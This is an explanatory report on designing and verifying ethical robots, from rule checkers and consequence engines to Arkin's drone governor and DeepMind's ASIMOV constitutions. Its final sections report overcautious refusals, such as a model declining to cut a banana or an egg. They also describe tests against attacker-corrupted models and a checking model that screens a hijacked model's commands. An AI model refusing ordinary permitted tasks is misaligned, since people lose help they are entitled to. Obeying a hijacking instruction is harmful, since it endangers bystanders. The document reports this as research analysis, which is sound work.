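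Anyone who writes down such a ranking must make clear which end takes priority. According to Charisi and colleagues, the German rule was that "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". They presumably mean that a car should damage property to avoid injuring someone, but a programmer could read it as an instruction to protect property first. Dennis and Fisher's notation could be misread in the same way. They put property at the "greater" end of the aircraft's ranking because "greater" in their system means less serious to violate. Adding a sentence such as "hit the fence, not the person" beside the formula would prevent a misreading that could reverse the robot's priorities.

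### Conditions that a program can check

Several research groups write ethical requirements as rules in a restricted form of English. The rules are known as SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each has a trigger, a response and sometimes a time limit or an exception. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give this example for a robot that helps patients dress:

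```
when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes
unless curtainsOpen
```

A lawyer or a nurse can read this rule, and a program can check it, provided the robot can detect whether the curtains are open. But the rule leaves a gap, because it requires nothing when the curtains are open, so a robot could obey it and leave a patient undressed all day. The format lets the writers fill the gap by adding a response to the exception, such as asking to close the curtains. That response might conflict with another rule, since a claustrophobic patient may insist on keeping them open.

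Feng and colleagues built a tool that checks a set of rules for four kinds of flaw. Two rules may conflict, one may be redundant, the set may be so restrictive that the robot cannot do its job, or the set may fail to prevent something that worried its writers. The tool translates the rules into logic and works out whether any sequence of events could satisfy them all. If none could, it identifies the rules responsible. In nine case studies, eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, in which the team found 62 issues.

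Later work has tried to make these tools easier for non-programmers to use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) lets users write and check requirements in one program, which four people from different disciplines evaluated. Non-technical users found the results of an earlier checker hard to understand, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help interpret them.

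A set of rules can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The procedure in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) ends when the people concerned have resolved every conflict and consider the rules comprehensive. This shows that the rules are consistent and that everyone has approved them, but not that they lead to the right behaviour.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

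The smart home that Dennis and Fisher built, which refused to evacuate people from a fire at night, shows how this can happen. Its software applied the principle of double effect, which they express as five conditions. An action is permissible only if:

1. the action itself does not have a negative value;
2. none of its intended consequences is bad;
3. at least one intended consequence is good;
4. no bad consequence is the means to a good one;
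5. the values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

At night, the chain of causes runs like this, with the designers' values in brackets:

```
turn lights on → lights on (-1) → people can see
→ people leave the house → people are safe (+10)
```

The software treats one thing as a cause of another if removing the first would also remove the second. Without the lights nobody would get out, so the lights, worth −1, are a means to safety, worth +10, which breaks the fourth condition. The sizes of the numbers don't matter, so the software would still reject the evacuation if the lights were worth −0.001 and safety were worth a million. In daylight people can see without the lights, so this problem does not arise.

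Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully understood the conditions when they wrote the description, and had missed what the fourth would do. They now favour moving the −1 from the lights to the electricity the lights use. That satisfies the fourth condition, because using electricity does not help anyone to escape.

However, in the printed model, the evacuation breaks the second and third conditions as well as the fourth. Its two intended consequences are that people leave the house and that the lights are on. The second condition fails because the lights being on has a value of −1. The third fails because leaving the house has no printed value, and "people are safe", the only consequence with a positive value, is not listed as intended.

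The table shows the check for the option of turning on the lights and evacuating at night. The check is based on the assumptions that the fire makes the house dangerous and that anything without a printed value is worth zero.

| Condition | Model as printed | With electricity use as a separate effect | With safety also listed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not negative | Pass | Pass | Pass |
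| 2. No bad intended consequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3. A good intended consequence | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Total above zero | Pass (+9) | Pass (+9) | Pass (+9) |

On these assumptions, the favoured repair is not enough. The designers would also have to state that the evacuation is intended to make people safe. Otherwise, the model as printed would rule out evacuating the house even in daylight.

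The second condition is also stated inconsistently. Dennis and Fisher write that every intended consequence must have a value of at least zero, and the table follows that version, but their formula requires a value above zero. A programmer who copied the formula would introduce an error: the robot would refuse to evacuate even with the fully repaired model, because having the lights on and leaving the house are both intended and both worth exactly zero.

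Dennis and Fisher call the printed model simplified, so their actual software may not have these extra faults. But the printed version is the kind of short, readable description that designers might show to a house's occupants for approval.

The model also has no fallback for cases where no option is permissible, and the designers need to specify one. Such a case arises at night, when the software can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Doing both fails, as the table shows. Turning on the lights alone gives a total of −1, while attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing each give 0, so all three fail the fifth condition.

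### Why approval is not enough

The occupants of the smart home could approve every line of its values without noticing that together the lines leave them in a burning house. They would probably agree that lights use electricity, that safety matters far more, and that nobody should use a bad thing as a means to a good one. This is a counterexample to some researchers' argument that a system is correct by construction, and needs no further checking, if the people concerned can read its values and sign them off.

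The designers would have learned more by describing a fire at night and asking people what the house should do than by asking more careful questions about their values. The answer would have been obvious to everyone, and the designers could have compared it with what the software chose. The values were right, so asking about them more carefully would not necessarily have exposed the fault.

This is the purpose of the sixth step. Dennis and Fisher used a general scenario for the smart home, in which the system should always evacuate if there is a fire, whatever the time of day or other conditions. For the aircraft they used four possible landing sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. They then used model checking, an automatic search through every possible run, to test the aircraft's choice for every combination of available sites.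 For example, it was supposed to land on the road only if there was no empty field. Writing out such cases can also expose gaps in the policy. The road and the field with power lines both put only property at risk, so the ranking of principles alone does not determine which is better.

For the delivery robot, a first set of scenarios might look like this:

| Situation | Expected answer | Likely fault if the robot does something else |
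|---|---|---|
| Patients block the corridor and eleven routine deliveries will be late | Wait | The weights let delays outweigh a harm |
| The corridor is empty and the risk of hurting someone is tiny | Go | The priority order has no threshold |
| Patients block the corridor and the robot is carrying blood for an operation | Wait, and call a porter to take the blood | Late blood counts as an ordinary delay |
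| Someone is lying on the floor and does not respond | Stop and call a nurse | The robot treats the person as an obstacle |

The people affected should give their answers before they see what the software does, so that its choice does not influence them. They may disagree, and the trade article on BS 8611 notes that checking a robot's ethics could produce different results with different users. If nurses and patients answer the same scenario differently, the designers must settle the question, or refer it to a person, before the robot is used.

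Some robots will also learn their users' values after they go into service, when no designer is there to ask. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a robot could recheck its ethics against standard scenarios each time it learns, and raise an alert if a user's preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

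## Building a robot that predicts consequences before it acts

A requirement such as "keep people from falling" is about results, so the robot needs software that predicts what each action would lead to. A consequence engine does this by simulation. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the best-known early example, a small wheeled robot that steered other robots away from a hole.

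### One cycle of the engine

The robot's ordinary controller can drive it without the engine. The engine runs alongside and repeats four steps:

1. *Generate.* The software lists actions the robot could take next, such as standing still or turning left.
2. *Simulate.* It copies the current positions of the robot and the people nearby into a simulator, then runs each action forward. The simulated people move too, so the engine predicts what will happen to them as well as to the robot.
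3. *Score.* It gives each predicted result one number for the robot and one for each person.
4. *Forbid or choose.* It applies an ethical rule to the scores and passes the outcome to the controller.

Winfield's article for the website Robohub, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), describes a last step in which the engine blocks actions with bad results but never prescribes one. If the engine blocks every action on the list except one that would save someone, it has in effect chosen the rescue. As with any governor, it can do this only if the rescue is on the list.

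Time limits how much the engine can simulate. The 2014 robot started a new cycle every half second, and its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could fit about 300 seconds of simulated movement. Winfield and colleagues simulated 10 seconds for each action, which allowed about 30 actions per cycle. In those 10 seconds the robot could travel at most a metre. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut the number of actions to 15. If a designer makes the simulations too short, the robot may notice a danger too late, but if they are too long, it may never test the action that would prevent the danger.

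### The rule and its scores

Winfield and colleagues suggest scoring danger from 0 to 10. A safe result scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. Slightly reworded, their rule for choosing is:

```
if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does:
    output the safe actions
else:
    output the action(s) least unsafe for the human
```

In their example, a woman is walking towards a hole she has not noticed. The robot is near the hole and has four possible actions.

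| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

The human's scores are not all the same, so the `else` branch applies. Her lowest score is 4, so the rule outputs "ahead right". The robot gives up two actions that are perfectly safe for itself and risks a collision to keep her from falling.

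If the robot were too far away to help, the human would score 10 in every row. The rule would treat her as "equally safe" in all of them, although she is in equal danger, so the robot would protect itself. That is sensible if the list of actions includes everything the robot could do, but this list leaves out calling for help.

Adding the two scores gives the same answer here, since "ahead right" totals 8 and the other actions total 10 or 20. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, partly explains the choice as the lowest combined score. But the two methods can give different answers. If the collision would wreck the robot, "ahead right" might score 10 for the robot and 4 for the human, a total of 14. A robot that minimised the total would then stand still while she fell. A robot following the printed rule would still save her, because it compares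 her scores first.

### A gap in the printed rule

Now suppose the woman is standing to the robot's right, well away from the hole. The hole is still straight ahead of the robot, and the robot would still hit her if it turned right.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Printed rule | With a second filter for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
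| Ahead | 10 | 0 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |

One action would hurt her and three would not, so her scores differ and the `else` branch applies again. It outputs every action that scores 0 for her, including the one that takes the robot into the hole, because it doesn't use the robot's own scores. If the robot's goal is beyond the hole and the controller picks the allowed action that leads most directly to it, the robot drives into the hole.

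This is a deduction from the printed rule, and nobody has reported a robot doing it. The real robot chose its actions using a weighted sum instead of the rule in this form. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the sum combined the robot's distance to its goal, the danger to itself, the danger to the others and its distance from them. The robot never fell into the hole. The risk is that a programmer will copy the short printed rule and assume it is complete.

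Dennis and colleagues wrote a new version of the engine, partly so that they could prove things about it, and this version fixes the problem. Its priority list puts humans above robots. The software first keeps the actions with the lowest score for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest score for the robot. In the example, the human filter leaves three actions and the robot filter removes "ahead". The controller then picks whichever of the remaining two brings the robot closer to its goal. The extra filter does not prevent the rescue in the earlier example, because the human filter leaves only "ahead right".

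This version also has limits, several of which Dennis and colleagues point out. It cannot accept even a tiny harm to a person to prevent a disaster for itself, so it would let itself be destroyed rather than pass slightly too close to someone. It also judges a result equally bad in every context. Because it simulates only one action at a time, it can choose a harmless step that leads to a place where every next step is harmful.

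The robot adds up the scores of all the humans, which is meant to reduce the number of people harmed. With the suggested scores, though, three low-speed collisions total 12 and one fall totals 10, so the robot would let one person fall into the hole if the only alternative was to bump into three. A designer who disagrees has to change the scores or rank falls above collisions.

### What happened with real robots

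The 2014 experiment used e-pucks, which are small, simple mobile robots. One, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, called H, played the human. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm wide in a 220 by 180 cm arena, and H could not detect it.

The simulator was too demanding for A's own computer, so it ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. A tracking system supplied the positions of both robots, and the programmers had entered the hole into A's model of the world beforehand, so A could not have responded if the surroundings had changed. The experiment therefore tested whether the engine could choose well when it had good information, but not whether A could do the harder job of getting that information.

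The engine tested movements to about 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal, rather than four actions. A weighted formula favoured movements towards A's goal. When the simulation showed H in danger, the formula also favoured movements towards H, and more strongly.

Winfield and colleagues first ran A alone, with its goal placed so that the direct route crossed the hole. A went around the hole every time. They then added H, heading straight for the hole, and A saved it in every run. In a typical run, A set off towards its goal, turned to intercept H after about four seconds, and continued to its goal once H was out of danger. As A approached, H's own obstacle avoidance made it turn away, so the rescue depended on H reacting as the simulator predicted, which a person looking at a phone might not do.

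The simulator modelled H as moving in a straight line at a constant speed, which was never quite true. The errors did little harm because the engine restarted from the latest positions every half second, and its predictions became more accurate as A got closer.

The third experiment added another proxy human, H2. Both started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the results of the 33 runs:

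| Proxy humans saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

Videos of the 14 failures showed that A started towards one of the two, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that both fell in. Winfield calls this dithering. He first wrote that the robot "changes its mind", but when a reader objected, he agreed that it had no mind to change and had only changed its decision.

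The successes depended a lot on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy human slightly earlier, and A was already on its way before the engine considered the other. If the first rescue was quick enough, A had time for the second.

### Whether the dithering is a bug

The dithering was not, strictly speaking, a bug, because the engine picked the best action every half second, as designed. The design did not require it to store its previous choices.

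The omission was partly deliberate. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not an engineering one. They also wanted to see what the robot would do when the two sides were evenly balanced.

Two rules are missing, however, and the argument applies more strongly to the rule for deciding whom to save, which is an ethical question. A rule for finishing a rescue once it has begun is much less controversial, since almost nobody would prefer that both people fall. One reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already thought of this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two exactly equal harms picks one at random and then sticks to its choice.

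In a robot sold to the public, the same behaviour would be a specification error, because the specification would rank results without requiring the robot to act consistently enough to achieve any of them. Testing with one person at a time would not reveal the fault, since A succeeded in every such run.

A rule for sticking to a choice could have helped A save many more of the proxy humans. A saved 22 of 66 across the 33 runs, and in 14 runs it lost both. Winfield says there was clearly time to save one in those 14 runs. If A had done so, with the other results unchanged, it would have saved 36.

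The rule would also make it harder for the robot to correct its errors. The robot makes its first choice when the people are furthest away, which is when its predictions are least reliable. If it commits to someone who then sees the hole and stops, it may keep going towards her while another person falls. Restarting every half second without any memory causes the dithering, but it also corrected the errors in the runs with one proxy human.

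The rule would not be morally neutral either, because it favours the person the sensors detect first, so someone in dark clothing could regularly be saved last. Designers might accept this, but they should do so knowingly.

As a compromise, the robot could abandon a rescue only if the person is no longer in danger, the robot can no longer reach them in time, or another action has become better by a clear margin. Engineers call this margin hysteresis. A household thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off at every tiny change in temperature. If the margin is too small, the robot will still keep switching between actions, and if it is too large, the robot will ignore a real change in the danger.

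### Vanderelst and Winfield's general design

The 2014 engine was tied to one robot and one arena. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) turned it into a general design with a separate ethical layer. The layer's *simulation module* makes the predictions, and its *evaluation module* reduces each one to a single number for how desirable the action is. The formula for that number defines the robot's ethics, so designers can change them without rebuilding the simulator.

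Vanderelst and Winfield tested the design on small humanoid Nao robots, one of which again played the human. The robot inferred where the "human" was going from the direction that Nao was facing. It then evaluated at most five actions: going to either of two marked places, or to one of three points on the human's expected path. Vanderelst and Winfield justify this short list by citing research that suggests people compare only two or three strategies at a time.

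Their formula for safety depends on *d*, the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a predicted safety of about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or lower, the action's score is that number. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys its orders. The boundary is at about 36 cm, so moving the human's predicted position from 35 cm to 37 cm from danger is enough to make the robot's safety and orders count. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the shape of the curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour. In a robot that worked with people, somebody would have to justify the 36 cm boundary.

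Using the same code throughout, the robot kept itself out of danger when nothing else was at stake, went into danger when ordered to, and stopped the human from reaching danger even at some risk to itself. In the last experiment, it delayed carrying out an order until it had stopped the human. But the "human" walked at no more than 3 cm per second, roughly one fortieth of normal walking speed, and the robot could move more than twice as fast.

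This robot also had a margin to prevent needless switching, so the layer imposed the best action only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Read literally, this rule would not solve the dilemma with H and H2, because two equally good rescues would have equal scores and the layer would impose neither. A designer who wants the robot to finish what it has started should compare each new option with the action already under way. Vanderelst and Winfield used only one proxy human, so their experiments did not test this dilemma.

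### What later robots added

The 2014 robot could test every possible movement only because its arena was small enough to divide into a grid. Bremner and colleagues thought this would be impossible in most real places, so their 2019 robot, also a Nao, simulates its ordinary tasks first. It generates three points for intercepting the human only if all of those tasks would leave the human too close to danger.

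They also stopped merging the predictions into one number, because such a number is hard for people to interpret and makes formal proofs harder. The software instead follows a strict priority order, starting with the human's distance from danger. Each comparison has a threshold, so a small change in a sensor reading does not reverse the decision. A recorder that they call an ethical black box logs the options, their scores and the reasons for each choice. With such a log, an investigator could have found the dithering without studying videos.

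One experiment shows how a designer can allow for bad predictions. The simulator misjudged travel times, so the robot tended to reach the human from the side instead of getting in front. The researchers added a low-priority rule that favoured places where the robot would arrive early and wait. It then stopped in the human's path, although closer to the danger than before. The researchers describe a single trial for each experiment, so the results show that the method can work but not how often.

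Other researchers have made the values adjustable. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) tests a simulated care robot whose governor can be set to favour a resident's autonomy more or less strongly and to accept more or less risk. Even a robot set to favour autonomy strongly did not break a built-in rule when most of the experts whose judgements it drew on disagreed with the action. At one point in a simulation, a robot with an extreme setting rated all its actions as equal, so builders still need to plan for ties.

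By 2026, much of the research on prediction in robots concerned *world models*, which learn from data how a scene will change after an action, so programmers no longer have to write the simulator by hand. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) presents them as a remedy for current learned robot controllers' failure to work out consequences before acting. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a design close to the 2014 one. A conventional search proposes up to a fixed number of actions and the learned model only ranks them, so engineers know in advance how much computing each step needs. This work is mainly about physical safety, and a builder would still have to add the ethical scoring. A learned model can also make wrong predictions in situations unlike its training data, and even a perfect ethical rule would then be judging the wrong outcome.

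Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, criticise consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans. A robot could pass every check and still do harm gradually, for example by interrupting a patient's rest many times a day, even if each interruption is acceptable on its own. They propose a filter that keeps a running total of how far the robot has departed from its norms. At each step, the filter changes the planned action as little as possible and adds a penalty for any violation that remains.

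If that penalty is too weak, the robot complies only partly. Suppose a robot has to shift its path by 1 metre to satisfy a norm. The formula from Batzorig and colleagues adds the square of the shift to the penalty. With a penalty of 1 for each metre still missing, the robot shifts by only half a metre. It complies fully only when the penalty is at least 2 per metre. A designer who wants a firm limit should therefore keep it outside the formula. Batzorig and colleagues support the idea with mathematical results and illustrative examples, not with trials among people.

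In July 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in the real world and that he did not expect any for some years.

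## Building a robot on rules, learned principles or written instructions

A consequence engine needs a simulator that can predict what people will do, and for many jobs nobody can build one. A robot can also judge actions without simulating them. It can check them against fixed rules, apply a principle that software has learned from past cases, or ask a language model to judge them using written instructions.

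### Ronald Arkin's governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known rule-based governor, which is meant to stop armed robots from breaking the laws of war. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype governor for a drone, run only in simulation. The governor sits between the software that proposes attacks and the hardware that carries them out, so the drone cannot fire unless the governor permits it.

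Its rules form two lists. *Prohibitions* cover attacks that the laws of war or the mission's orders forbid, such as one on a hospital. *Obligations* cover attacks that the orders require, such as one on an enemy convoy. Each rule has a description for human readers and a logical formula for the software. The formula that protects cultural sites is:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
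```

"Discriminated" means that the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term store, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. The orders for each mission go into a short-term store.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor makes five checks:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack is a military necessity.
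2. The robot's certainty about the target is above a threshold set for the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected damage to civilians and buildings within a limit.

If any check fails, the drone does not attack. The fourth check requires an order to attack the target, even if the target is lawful. In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its controller proposed an attack. The third check failed because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The governor blocked the attack and reported to the planner which rule had applied.

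A major advantage of this design is being able to name the rule behind each refusal. Nallur adds that prohibitions suit cases where a violation would have very serious consequences, because software that enforces a prohibition correctly can never choose an action that breaks it. The disadvantage, as with any fixed limits, is that designers must choose the rules beforehand. Contradictions are also a problem, and even simple ones made it hard to guarantee how an early governor built on formal logic would behave.

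The guarantee also covers only what the software has on record. The landmark rule blocks an attack if the software has recorded a landmark near the target. If the cemetery is missing from the drone's map, the formula is false and the third check passes. Builders could instead require positive evidence that no protected site is nearby, although the drone would then refuse some lawful attacks.

A programmer could also misread the word "satisfied", which Arkin and colleagues use in two opposite ways. They call the prohibitions satisfied when all their formulas are false, and the obligations satisfied when at least one formula is true. If the programmer wrote one function for both lists, using the obligations test, the third check would pass only when an attack was forbidden.

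### Why proportionality is hard to compute

The fifth check is meant to enforce the principle of proportionality. According to the philosopher Maciek Zając, this principle forbids combatants from causing collateral harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

Arkin and colleagues turn the principle into a search. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries the release positions that break no prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If that damage is above the limit, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the drone does not attack. In a second simulation, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The software found a position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

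Arkin and colleagues write that the governor minimises casualties, but the search procedure they published minimises them only for the most effective weapon that stays within the limit. In their sample figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile has a 20% chance and can harm civilians up to 20 feet away. Once the search finds an acceptable position for the bomb, it ends, so the software never checks whether the missile would spare the taxi. Putting effectiveness first is a moral choice, although it looks like a programming detail.

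The limit comes from a table based on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low, 3 and 4 allow medium, and 5 allows high. Arkin and colleagues rate the targets in their simulations as 2, which they call relatively low, but they describe the convoy's importance as moderate. If "moderate" means 3, the drone may cause medium damage instead of low.

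Nallur objects that no known governor can make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. Arkin's governor produces an answer only after people have rated the target, defined "low" and "medium" damage, and decided how much damage each rating justifies. Those decisions are the judgement of proportionality, and the software only applies them. A defender could reply that fixed limits at least make commanders state their standards in advance, so that lawyers can examine them. But a target's value can change within minutes, as when a convoy turns back, and the rating will then be wrong unless somebody updates it.

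Arkin and colleagues describe the values in the table as purely hypothetical. They also call it a major assumption that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use the design.

When it is unclear whether an armed drone should fire, holding fire is usually the safest response. A care robot often has no such fallback, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that deciding not to act is also a moral decision.

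### Principles learned from cases

When two duties conflict and nobody can write a general rule, people may still agree about particular cases. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson train software on cases where people agree. Their early medical adviser began with duties from a standard work on biomedical ethics. According to Nallur, it then derived general rules from training cases, with the aim of finding rules that trained medical ethicists would accept. When a patient refused an antibiotic, it recommended that the nurse try again. The software explained its advice, but the Andersons never tested it with real users. They have since used the approach in an eldercare robot that decides whether to remind a patient about medicine.

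The method scores each action on each duty, with a positive score if the action fulfils the duty and a negative score if it violates it. Ethicists state which action is right in each training case, and the software searches for a rule about the scores that reproduces their answers.

The following example uses invented scores between −2 and +2. A patient refuses a medicine, and an eldercare robot must either call a nurse or accept the refusal. For a heart tablet that a confused patient refuses, calling scores +2 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting her choice, while accepting scores −2 and +1. Calling is therefore 4 points better at preventing harm and 2 points worse at respecting choice. The ethicists judge five cases like this:

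| Case | Harm prevented by calling | Cost to patient's choice | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet, patient confused | 4 | 2 | Call |
| Antibiotic, patient has an irrational fear of pills | 3 | 2 | Call |
| Mild painkiller | 1 | 2 | Accept |
| Vitamin pill | 0 | 2 | Accept |
| Heart tablet, refused after a long talk with the doctor | 4 | 4 | Accept |

One rule that fits all five is:

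```
call the nurse if harm prevented >= 2 and cost to choice <= 2
```

A new patient refuses a blood-pressure tablet because she has forgotten what it is for. Calling the nurse scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting choice, while accepting her refusal scores −1 and +1. Calling scores 2 points higher on preventing harm and 2 points lower on respecting choice, so the robot calls the nurse.

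However, a rule that required at least 3 points of prevented harm would fit the five cases equally well, and the robot would then accept the refusal. No ethicist has judged a case with 2 points, so the robot's decision depends on how the software chooses between rules that fit. Builders can look for such gaps by generating all the rules that fit and asking the ethicists about a case where those rules give different answers.

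If an assistant miscopies one of the ethicists' answers into the computer, that wrong label can do more damage than a missing case.

| Case with the wrong label | Rule the software learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, entered as "accept" | Call if harm prevented is at least 4 and cost to choice is at most 2 | The robot no longer calls about the antibiotic or the blood-pressure tablet |
| Heart tablet refused after a talk with the doctor, entered as "call" | Call if harm prevented is at least 2 | The robot ignores the patient's right to refuse |
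| Vitamin pill, entered as "call" | No rule of this kind fits | The software can report a contradiction |

The mistake over the vitamin pill is the least dangerous, because it is the only one the software can detect. The other two produce short, plausible rules that agree with every recorded case. The wrong label on the heart tablet is especially harmful because that was the only case in which respect for the patient's choice decided the answer. With that label wrong, no case leads the software to include choice in the rule.

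A builder can find such critical cases by removing one case at a time from the training set and repeating the learning. If removing a case changes the rule a lot, a second ethicist should check that case, and the training set needs more like it. Some learning programs tolerate a few exceptions, which protects against wrong labels, but they might discard a correct case because it is unusual.

Ethicists may find it easier to judge cases than to state a general principle, and the result is still a short rule that people can read. The rule can also settle new cases, provided they involve the same duties. If nobody listed privacy as a duty, the software could not learn to protect it, however many cases it was given, because no score would record when an action violated privacy. The scores are also moral judgements, so two careful people could score the same refusal differently and get different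 behaviour from the same rule.

### Constitutions for robots run by language models

In 2009 roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that language models have removed this obstacle. They tested models that follow a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that the software adds to the start of each request.

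To check an instruction, the software gives the model a camera image, a description of the situation, the instruction and the constitution, and prompts it to determine whether the instruction breaks any rules. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flagged this as breaking a rule about fire hazards, cited the rule and suggested turning off the stove first. The model thus works as a governor whose rules don't have to be written as formulas.

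Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their constitutions automatically. One model suggested dangerous changes to photographs of homes and offices, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and a second model edited the pictures. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for each new scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program combined the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.

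They also had a model invent situations in which a rule gave the wrong result, then amend the rule. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure the effect of constitutions. Its questions come from the edited pictures, reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments, and moral dilemmas, including some from science fiction. For most questions, the model must decide whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often its answers match people's. Random guessing would score about 50%.

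They ran the test twice. The second time, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. This imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal model | Corrupted model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
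| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a best average of 84.3% as their main result. For an uncorrupted model, though, the best constitution in the table scores only about 4 points higher than no constitution. Most of the benefit appears when the model is corrupted. Even that comparison favours the constitutions, because a model without one was asked a different and vaguer question, whether the instruction was desirable. Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 constitutions, so some of the best one's score will be due to luck.

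Adding or amending rules did not always help. The normal model was less accurate with the 32 generated rules than with no rules. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. A builder therefore has to test each new version of a constitution, even if every change looks like an improvement.

In a live demonstration over video calls, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and refused to let the knife be used on a hand. On another occasion it refused to cut a banana, misapplying a reasonable rule in its constitution that protected fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana refusal as a failure of common sense, but they do not count the egg refusal as an error because people disagree about using animals for food.

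They also tested whether a second model could catch dangerous commands from a robot's main model after an attacker had taken control of the main model. The seven test commands would have made a self-driving robot hit a pedestrian or drive off a bridge, for example. With no constitution and a simple prompt, the checking model judged five of the seven correctly. It caught all seven with some constitutions, and also with no constitution when the prompt told it to reason in steps and treat the situation as real. Seven commands are too few to show which remedy works better. The test also covers only cases where the attacker has not taken control of the checking model.

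Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check every instruction, but they did not build one. They state that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

### Google's newer robots

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces the second version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, whose questions are closer to a robot's actual work. One part gives the model the limits of a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asks it to point to the objects the robot may lift. Another shows videos in which a danger develops. Models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text, so a model that can explain a safety rule well may still fail to recognise when it applies. According to *ARC* (2026), small models that can run on the robot also scored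 lower than large ones in data centres. This is a problem for any robot that must work without an internet connection.

On 30 July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics 2, in which a reasoning model plans the task and calls a second model to move the robot. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced another version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain.

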